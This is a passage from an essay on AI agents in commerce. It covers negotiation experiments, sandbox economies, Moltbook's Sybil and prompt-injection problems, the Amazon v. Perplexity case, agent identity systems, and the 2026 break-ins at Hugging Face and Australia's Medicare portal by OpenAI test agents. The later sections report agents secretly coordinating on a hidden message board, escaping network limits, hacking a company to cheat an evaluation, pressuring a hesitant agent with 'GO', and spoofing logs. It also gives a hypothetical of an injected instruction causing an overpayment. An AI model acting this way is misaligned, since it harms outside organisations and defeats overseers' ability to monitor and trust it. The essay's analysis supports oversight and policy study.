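Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Pactum's agents, which negotiated for Walmart, still faced human negotiators on the suppliers' side. This is a modest safeguard for both companies, because a person may notice that a term makes no sense and question it. Reid and colleagues expect suppliers to adopt agents too, which would make this safeguard rarer.

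*When LLM Agents Negotiate* explains that automation lets a large buyer bargain with suppliers that are too small to justify a human negotiator's time. Any systematic error then repeats across all of those contracts. Small suppliers are also the least likely to have the data to compare deals. If they use cheap agents of their own, they will be in the same position as the weak sellers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who lost up to 14 percent.

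It is uncertain how far such losses would carry over to real commerce. The goods in Project Deal were cheap, and the traders were colleagues who had volunteered. In *Magentic Marketplace*, neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier deals, so a restaurant could cheat a customer without losing her future business. Repeated dealings might deter sellers from cheating, although they did not in the study of credence goods.

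Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Newer models probably exceed budgets less often, but they won't necessarily remove the inequality. The same company sold Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 at the same time, and people will presumably keep choosing between expensive and cheap agents.

None of these experiments included a public body as a party, so they provide no evidence about how agents would bargain under procurement rules or whether a losing bidder could use the records to challenge an award.

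### Separating agents' markets from the human economy

Another way to limit the damage from bad deals is to control how far their effects spread. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a "sandbox economy" of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Its *permeability* is how much it and the rest of the economy affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design something else, and they warn that a sudden crash like the 2010 flash crash could then spread from the agents' markets to the wider economy.

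They suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, with rules and some human oversight whenever anyone exchanges it for ordinary money. Suppose a ministry's agents buy computing time with credits and the ministry settles the balance in dollars once a day. If the agents bid the price up a hundredfold overnight, officials would have until the daily settlement to notice and refuse to pay.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to use such markets to make bargaining fairer. They draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone starts with equal resources. If each user received the same amount of agent currency, a rich person's agent couldn't outbid a poor person's just because its user had more money. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid more effectively, and in Anthropic's experiment, where everyone started with $100,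 people with the better model got better prices.

Critics could object that barriers take away much of what makes agents valuable, and the proposal itself describes a completely sealed agent economy as "useless". A ministry needs real servers, so every hardware purchase would have to cross the barrier. If an official checks each crossing, the ministry still needs human sign-off for every purchase and has to use an extra currency as well. A barrier makes more sense for goods that agents mostly trade among themselves, such as computing time or data, because few of those transactions need to reach the outside economy.

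It may also be easy to get around. A supplier could offer 3 percent off to any customer whose agent pays directly in dollars. The supplier avoids the rules and the customer saves money, while the risk of a wider crash falls on everyone. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that no single actor controls permeability and that changing it requires collective action. Barriers on stock exchanges hold because the law requires trading firms to use licensed brokers, but nothing similar applies to an agent that buys servers. Card networks could enforce some limits because there are few of them, though they see only the payment, not the negotiation behind it.

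A government could more easily impose a barrier on its own purchases, because it could start without waiting for the rest of the economy to agree. A finance ministry could require every agency's agents to buy through one marketplace that delivers competing offers together, records prices for comparison and waits a day before paying. Suppliers that want public contracts would have to join. The government would lose any discounts available elsewhere, and some small suppliers might stay away.

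## Knowing whose agent it is: Moltbook, Amazon v. Perplexity and proposed identity systems

A government marketplace gains little from collecting ten offers for each purchase if nine come from agents of the same supplier. To rule this out, its operators have to know which company is behind each agent. The operators of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, could not even tell whether its members were agents.

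### One owner, many agents

On Moltbook, agents post, comment and vote while people read. Within days the site had 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could open the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site didn't limit registrations, so a simple program could have added millions more. A person could also pose as an agent by sending an ordinary web request. By 5 February the site claimed more than 1.6 million agents (Fortune, 2026). But Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted only 27,269 agents over nine days in *Agents in the Wild*, so most of the registered agents had probably never posted.

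Members had a reputation score called karma. One account in the exposed database had 502,223 points and 18 followers. The score was unreliable because an owner with many agents could have them vote for one another. The database also held every account's secret key, so an intruder could take over a respected agent's account and post under its name. The operators closed the holes about three hours after Wiz first contacted them.

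Some posts were attacks on the agents that read them. Norway's Simula Research Laboratory collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments over 72 hours and found 506 attempted prompt injections, about one in every 45 items (*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026)). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that these attacks can spread because one agent's output is another's input. A Simula researcher said that someone had instructed the worst offenders to behave this way (Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*). Stopping these agents for good would therefore have meant finding their owners.

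In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence. How well this works depends on what each identity costs. If 500 honest customers have reviewed a seller and each new identity costs $c$ dollars, a rival needs about $500c$ dollars to post as many reviews. On Moltbook, $c$ was close to zero. If a marketplace linked every agent to a registered company, and setting up a company cost $100, the rival would need $50,000. That would deter a restaurant owner, but perhaps not a supplier that wants a large public contract.

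A supplier can fool a ministry with far fewer identities. Many purchasing rules call for three quotes. One supplier could send three agents under different names to offer the servers at $9,900, $10,000 and $10,100, and the ministry's file would appear to show a proper competition. If the ministry later refused to deal with the winner because the servers were faulty, the supplier could return under a fourth name.

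### May an agent enter a shop that forbids it?

Moltbook let agents in without knowing whose they were. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves so that it can decide which ones to let in, and its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is the main test of whether it can require them to do so.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how it works on Amazon's site. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions on where to go next. The user's browser carries out the instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

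Browsers normally identify themselves with a *user-agent string*, a line of text sent with each request. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". Amazon sued a few days later.

Amazon thinks shopping agents should respect a retailer's decision not to take part, just as food-delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. Perplexity called this position "a bully tactic to scare disruptive companies" (Digital Commerce 360 (2025)). In its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon also claims a right to know and control who enters its private servers, partly to protect customers' data. Perplexity answers that users may choose whatever AI they want. It suspects that Amazon's real objection is that agents "don't have eyeballs" for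 Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

The delivery comparison is weaker than it looks, because Comet's user already has an Amazon account and is ordering from Amazon directly. The assistant is more like a friend sitting at the customer's keyboard. Since 2025, Amazon has also tested its own feature, Buy for Me, which buys goods from other shops' websites. But a shop has good reasons to want to know when software is placing an order. The software might misread a page and order the wrong quantity, for example.

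The courts have mostly dealt with the narrower question of whether an agent's access to a site is authorised. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that Amazon was likely to win under this law and temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. Perplexity appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute supported the appeal, as did digital-rights groups and the browser maker Mozilla (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)).

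The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in a user's address. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site, so the assistant's actions were Perplexity's own (Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*). One judge suggested at the hearing that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter (Stockopedia).

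On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and lifted the ban. The court reasoned that the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. Because the assistant is only a tool, it was the user who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

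The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). An agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's servers might still break the law. The outcome therefore depends on which computer sends the request, although this makes little difference to the customer or to the security of the order.

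The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. This could shift the legal risk to customers, who have agreed to those terms. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees a difficult trade-off. If any website can make a visit unlawful by adding a clause, people can get into legal trouble without noticing. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and it isn't obvious why the law should ignore them.

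On 20 September, before a court had resolved this, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. A day later Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and accused the company of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

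No court has issued a final ruling on whether a user's permission is enough when the platform objects, and the appeals ruling did not say whether an agent must identify itself. If agents must identify themselves and platforms can refuse any of them, honest developers will lose access to competitors whose agents pose as Chrome. A duty to identify would probably work better if large platforms also needed a reason, such as a security risk, to refuse an agent. However, shops can normally choose their business partners, and a small shop may not be able to handle the traffic.

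### From identifier to redress

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as safe roads need traffic lights as well as driving lessons. They list technical systems outside the agents that could link them to people, shape their dealings and help to repair harm. For the ministry's server purchase, the main parts could fit together like this:

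1. **Identifier.** The ministry gives its agent an identifier and a secret cryptographic key, with which the agent signs every message. The identifier belongs to this particular copy of the agent, because another copy of the same model may work for someone else. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is working on signatures of this kind for web traffic under the name Web Bot Auth. Any program can copy Chrome's user-agent string, but it can't produce the signature without the key.
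2. **Proof of authority.** The ministry signs a statement that the agent may buy server hardware for up to 20,000 dollars until 30 June. The supplier's agent checks the ministry's signature before it starts to negotiate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company published in 2025, uses signed "mandates" for a similar purpose in consumer shopping.
3. **Separate channel.** The supplier receives agents through a different entrance from its human customers. If agents flood it with requests, the supplier can slow or close that entrance while people keep ordering.
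4. **Signed records.** When the agents agree, each signs the final terms together with a digital fingerprint of the messages that led to them. Each side keeps the other's signature, so neither can alter its copy later without detection. Stock exchanges needed a central database to join up their members' records, but here the two halves fit together because each contains the other's signature.
5. **Revocation.** The ministry can reduce or withdraw the agent's authority in an online register that the supplier can consult.
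6. **Redress.** If something goes wrong, the identifier leads the supplier to a person or office that has to answer for the agent. The two sides then need a procedure to report the incident, settle the dispute and, where possible, undo the deal.

Signed records would still not show whether "deadline" meant arrival or dispatch, unless the terms defined it.

Chan and colleagues point out that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, but that an organisation can benefit from ways to intervene in its agents' actions or reverse them even if few others have adopted them. The ministry could therefore start with controls on its own agent while standards for identifiers develop.

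### Checking authority when the deal closes

In the example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer cuts its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start. Suppose the buyer is the ministry and the agents settle on $15,000.

| | Agent that checks only at the start | Agent that also checks at commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday: the ministry sets the limit at 20,000 | The check passes and talks begin | The check passes and talks begin |
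| Wednesday: the ministry cuts the limit to 10,000 | The agent keeps using its old copy | The agent keeps using its old copy |
| Thursday: the agents settle on 15,000 | The agent signs, 5,000 over the limit | The register refuses, so the agent doesn't sign |

If the check and the signature are separate steps, the limit can still change between them. The register might approve a price a second before the ministry cuts the limit, and the agent might sign a second after. To prevent this, the register can reserve the money when it approves the deal, much as a hotel reserves an amount on a guest's credit card. The ministry then knows that its cut applies only to money that hasn't been reserved.

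Reservations also prevent a second error. With a limit of 10,000 dollars, the agent could buy servers for 8,000 from each of two suppliers. Both purchases would be under the limit, but together they cost 16,000. The register should therefore approve a price $p$ only if

$$p \le L - S$$

where $L$ is the current limit and $S$ is everything the agent has already spent or reserved. After the first purchase only 2,000 dollars remain, and the second purchase fails. Neither supplier could have detected this alone, because neither knew about the other's sale.

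The ministry's agent might skip the check because of a fault or tampering, so it would be safer if no deal took effect until the register had signed it too. The supplier would then see the register's answer, which must not give away the ministry's limit. Even a plain yes or no could reveal the limit if the supplier asked about one price after another. Eight answers are enough to find a limit between 0 and 20,000 dollars to within 100 dollars. The register should therefore answer only once both agents have signed a price.

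Another method is to issue credentials that expire quickly. If each one lasts five minutes, an old limit can stay in force for at most five minutes, and the supplier doesn't need to contact a register. But an agent that runs all year would need about 105,000 renewals. Both methods also need a rule for when the ministry's system is down. If suppliers accept old credentials during an outage, an attacker can cause an outage to use authority that the ministry has withdrawn. For server purchases, it seems better to wait until the system is back, because an hour's delay would do little harm.

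When the buyer is a government, the register also needs legal force. Under the *Merrill* rule, a supplier to the United States government might get the register's approval and still have no contract. Congress could solve this by making that approval binding, at least for ordinary purchases below a certain amount.

### Who should build it

Private firms have good reasons to build much of this themselves. Chan and colleagues note that people may be more willing to deal with an agent if they know they can obtain a remedy when it causes harm. Card payments depend on that kind of trust, so Visa and Mastercard have both introduced ways for merchants to recognise approved shopping agents. Firms can also change technical standards faster than legislatures can change laws.

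On this view, governments would mainly provide what firms cannot. Only a state can officially confirm that a company exists or that an agent belongs to a ministry. Governments may also need to monitor for failures that spread across many markets, because no single firm earns enough from preventing them to cover the cost.

Supporters of a legal mandate can point to Perplexity, which didn't identify its assistant and had a commercial reason not to. Fraudsters have a stronger reason not to identify their agents, so a voluntary system would mostly attract agents that cause little trouble. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe gaps in coordination that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

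Chan and colleagues compare identity systems with licence plates, which supports a mandate, because few drivers would pay for plates if the law didn't require them. But the police can stop a car without plates on a public road, whereas anyone can run a freely available model at home without an identifier. A mandate would have to apply where an agent needs something from a regulated body, such as a bank or a government website, because a law requiring every agent to carry an identifier would be much harder to enforce.

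Public bodies' own agents are a sensible place to start. A ministry has little claim to anonymity when it spends public money, and members of parliament could use a public list of its agents to see which purchases to ask about. There should still be exceptions. A consumer regulator checking whether a shop charges agents higher prices can't learn much if its test buyer announces who sent it.

Most official work so far consists of voluntary guidance or covers only part of the problem:

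- **United States.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In the same month its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how existing standards for logging in and delegating access could apply to agents. The paper's examples concern agents inside an enterprise, which is easier than dealing with a stranger's agent. NIST can recommend standards but can't impose them on private firms.
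- **Singapore.** The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, link it to a responsible person or department, and restrict what it can access. It is voluntary.
- **European Union.** Since August 2026 the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This helps a salesperson who is negotiating with a purchasing agent. It doesn't help an online shop whose software handles the order.
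- **China.** Since July 2025 a state service has offered people a "network number" with which they can prove their identity online. It identifies people and was not designed for agents, but it could support a system that links agents to their owners.

### Privacy, small developers and large platforms

An identity system can easily become a surveillance system. If a register approves every purchase, whoever runs it can see who buys what from whom. Chan and colleagues stress that linking an agent to a legal identity doesn't require publishing that identity. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or a counterparty could learn only that a real person is responsible.

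*Selective disclosure* makes the second option possible. A credential might contain a citizen's name, address and age, and her agent's permission to order medicine. The issuer replaces each item with a fingerprint and signs the list of fingerprints. To place an order, the agent reveals only the age and the permission, and the pharmacy checks that both match their fingerprints on the signed list. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a person is over 18 without revealing her age. EU countries must offer residents a digital identity wallet with selective disclosure by the end of 2026.

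The same techniques could reduce Sybil attacks without requiring real names. An issuer could give each person one pseudonym per website. Moltbook could then have counted one vote per owner, and nobody could have matched an owner's Moltbook pseudonym with the one she used at a pharmacy.

But selective disclosure hides information only from some parties. China's network number lets a user prove who she is without giving a website her name, but the state, which runs the service, knows it. The company that makes an agent may also see a great deal. In November 2026 users sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even when they had switched off access to their browsing history and never opened the assistant (Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). No court has tested the claim yet. A credential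 that hides the user's name from the pharmacy wouldn't prevent this kind of tracking. Selective disclosure also doesn't help if a dominant shop refuses to serve anyone who won't reveal everything.

Small developers may find the requirements expensive. If certification costs $20,000 a year, a developer with a million users pays 2 cents per user, while one with a thousand users pays $20 per user. A public body could offer a cheap basic certificate, or base the fee on how many users an agent has or how much it spends.

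Whoever keeps the list of accepted agents can use it against competitors. A marketplace might approve its own agent in a day and a rival's in six months, citing security as the reason for the delay. A government minister who can revoke approval of a citizen's agent could cut her off from shops and public services. An independent issuer, published criteria and a right of appeal would limit both risks.

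### What a valid credential doesn't show

A credential proves who an agent works for and what it may do, but it is little evidence of whether the agent will behave well. Amazon claims that Meta's agent Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. A signature from Meta would prove that the agent was Muse but wouldn't settle the dispute. An outside tester could certify how Muse handles passwords, but only for the version tested.

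Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn people and agents away from agents without certain safeguards, as browsers flag sites without a secure connection. The browser warnings are useful, but many fraudulent sites now have valid security certificates. A certificate shows that the connection is secure and goes to the named site, but many visitors wrongly think it means the site is honest. Certificates for agents could be misread in the same way.

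Prompt injection shows the problem most clearly. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in its product page that makes the ministry's agent agree to pay 9,990 dollars for servers worth 8,000. Every check would still pass, because the agent is genuine, the price is under the limit, the register approves it and both sides sign. The ministry would have a complete record of the purchase but would have overpaid by 1,990 dollars.

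The record still helps afterwards. If an auditor finds the hidden instruction, the ministry can show which supplier published it, and the marketplace can revoke that supplier's credential. Revocation is a weaker penalty when a new identity is cheap. A supplier that can register another company for $100 may return the same day, unless the marketplace also checks who owns the new company.

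## The break-ins of 2026: Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal

Credentials and signed records help when an agent asks to deal with somebody. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing entered the systems of two organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. The organisations were Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

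OpenAI operated all of these agents, so neither case shows agents bargaining for different principals. At Hugging Face, the agents coordinated without permission and harmed an outsider. In the Medicare case, the outsider didn't know for almost three months that anything had happened.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their safeguards for the test, but the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had discovered in May that they could leave notes for each other in an internal system that supplied software packages. OpenAI unknowingly wiped this message board in early July when it rebuilt the system. By 8 July the agents had set up another one and found a way onto the internet.

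The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which summarises an independent inquiry.

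OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune (2026)).

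Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their authority. One reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent can't give permission it doesn't have, but OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. This is a problem for any plan that relies on agents to refuse improper orders.

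### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI could read every log and switch off every agent. Its staff saw signs of trouble well before the break-in, but they did not connect it to their own agents until a week after it ended:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring alert led responders to the test and the board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
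- **5 July.** Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package system. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing two days later.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July.** An alert revealed agents at work inside OpenAI's own network.
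- **20 July.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When it warned Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. Hugging Face had detected the attack but had not identified the attacker, even though the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its evidence. OpenAI had the agents' logs but didn't know they recorded this attack. The companies made the connection only by comparing their evidence.

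The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen it in May. Knight Capital's staff also failed to act on emailed warnings in 2012. Complete visibility is of limited use if the people who see a warning can't stop the work, or don't tell the people who can.

### Outside investigators on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The investigators were unpaid, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note a removal.

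OpenAI also decided what the investigators would examine. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, though the published version gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the first signs in May and OpenAI's response after 13 July. The investigators could therefore say a good deal about the agents, but much less about why people at the company had not stopped them.

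Agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to deceive the scoring program, according to Greenblatt. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze. So even an investigator with the operator's full records can't assume they are accurate.

METR now argues that independent investigators should examine the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months (The Decoder). In July, no body had the role for AI agents that American air accident investigators have for crashes, where they set the scope of an inquiry themselves and can demand evidence.

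### What Services Australia could not know

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, an OpenAI agent was looking for public figures on how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and read non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information.

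OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of earlier agent runs, but it told nobody in Australia for another four weeks. On 26 August, Australia's federal and state leaders discussed the country's new AI laws (Prime Minister of Australia, *Meeting of National Cabinet*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but they did not discuss the incident, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

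The notice came by email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, to an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Drawing on documents tabled in parliament, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that the news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government added more than a week.

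The agency could probably have found odd requests to a public web page in its records, if anyone had known to look. It could not have learned from those records that an AI agent sent the requests, what the agent's operator had asked it to do, or whether OpenAI still had copies of the files. Because the agent didn't use anyone's account or password, no user could have noticed a suspicious login. An identifier on OpenAI's outgoing traffic might have identified the company, but the agency would still have needed a reason to examine that traffic.

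### The inquiry and the government's response

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 6 October. He said the company had waited in order to learn more of the facts, and had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the intrusion might never have become known without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

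Altman declined to appear at the hearing, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). When a member asked whether staff had used AI to write the email, Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. According to Antena 3, Guardian Australia then reported that staff had used AI for parts of the text.

In late November the minister responsible for Services Australia tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a senator had requested. They gave the public a detailed account of who knew what and when.

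The government had also commissioned a rapid review from its own departments and agencies. On 10 November it released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it withheld the findings. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested the reason was national security. Marles said the review showed Australia had very good cybersecurity protections, a claim that outsiders can't check without the findings.

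The government plans a safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on developers for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The recommendation on mandatory reporting is that the government "consider" it, though some headlines presented it as settled (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The published text creates no new duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to bring legislation to parliament in 2027.

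| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who detected the intrusion | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, about eight weeks later |
| Who identified the operator | Both companies, by comparing evidence | OpenAI, from its own logs |
| Who told the public first | Hugging Face on 16 July, without naming the attacker | The prime minister, in late September |
| Who investigated | Both companies, then METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, Services Australia, other government agencies and a parliamentary committee |
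| What outsiders could examine | OpenAI's records, for six days and within dates it chose | OpenAI's answers and the documents the government tabled |

### What an injured outsider can enforce

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It also delayed other large training runs. These precautions were costly and probably useful, but Hugging Face could not have required them and can't prevent OpenAI from reversing them. The same is true of the invitation to METR and Redwood Research.

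In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see warnings like those of May and June without having to wait until after the harm to be invited in. However, they would depend on the company for access, and nobody has promised to let them warn an affected outsider directly. Six companies, including OpenAI, then signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a victim can't sue a company for breaking it.

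The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has more power. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents and obtain binding orders, but it enforces those orders itself. Australia's planned regulator would probably work similarly.

None of these responses gives affected third parties an enforceable right. Hugging Face could still sue under ordinary law, for instance for negligence. It would then have to prove that OpenAI took too little care. OpenAI's published list of missed warnings would help prove this, which gives the next company in this position a reason to publish less.

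Hacking law is a poor fit for these break-ins. The American statute at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity allows some civil suits, but only for intentional access. The appeals court in that case also held that only a person can access a computer. If other courts agree, the agents can't have broken this law, and OpenAI can argue that none of its employees intended the access.

Australia's police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government was the victim and could presumably have reported the crime. Albanese described the direct effects as minor, and OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty.

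### The case for mandatory notice

The Medicare case is the best argument for a legal duty to notify affected parties within a fixed time. A victim can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about, and OpenAI, the only party that knew, had nothing to gain from announcing it early. Kwon called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated", so somebody with worse intentions could have found the same weakness while OpenAI was gathering facts.

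OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a reporting requirement and acknowledged that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report (Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*). Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. But OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents attacked a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune, unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while the company denied that its lawyers had done so. OpenAI said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

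A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours to report the Medicare incident after recording it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did but still about eight weeks after the intrusion. The rule would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI contacted the company on the day it found the stolen credentials.

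The rule must also specify who receives the notice. OpenAI's email would have met a bare requirement to "notify" the agency, but it sat unread for a day and a half. A better rule would require a call to a named security contact and a copy of the notice to a national authority available at all hours. The authority could then see whether one company's agents had entered several organisations, which no victim could see alone.

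### Objections to a deadline

**False alarms.** OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 100,000, a billion runs produce 10,000 false alarms, and a regulator that received all of them would probably miss the serious cases. The Australian recommendation could cause this problem because it covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. A narrower reporting duty could apply once a company has evidence that its agent entered someone else's system without permission.

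But the threshold can't be too high either. If the reporting period begins only when a company fully understands an incident, companies that investigate slowly get more time. OpenAI could have argued throughout August that it was still establishing the facts. An early notice that says what is uncertain, followed by a fuller report, would address this better than a single deadline.

Announcing a weakness before anyone has fixed it can help attackers. This is a good reason to delay publication, but not to keep the victim uninformed. OpenAI had shown in July that it could warn someone quickly and privately. It discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of its package system, and it told the software's developer about the flaw the next day.

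OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for incidents, which a small developer could not afford. An essay by geomastery cites an Australian government review that concedes compliance reporting draws scarce cybersecurity staff away from responding to incidents. Criminal penalties might also discourage AI companies from building data centres in Australia, according to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*.

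Most of this cost comes from searching. Telling a victim about an intrusion the company has already found costs very little, so cost is a weak objection to a narrow duty to notify victims. But the cost of searching does point to a flaw in that duty, because a company that must report only the intrusions it finds can avoid having to report them by not searching.

### Reporting laws already in force

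Older laws mostly place the duty to report a breach on the organisation whose data was taken. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, an organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Such a rule doesn't help when the organisation doesn't know about the breach, and it doesn't cover files without personal data.

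Newer AI laws place duties on developers:

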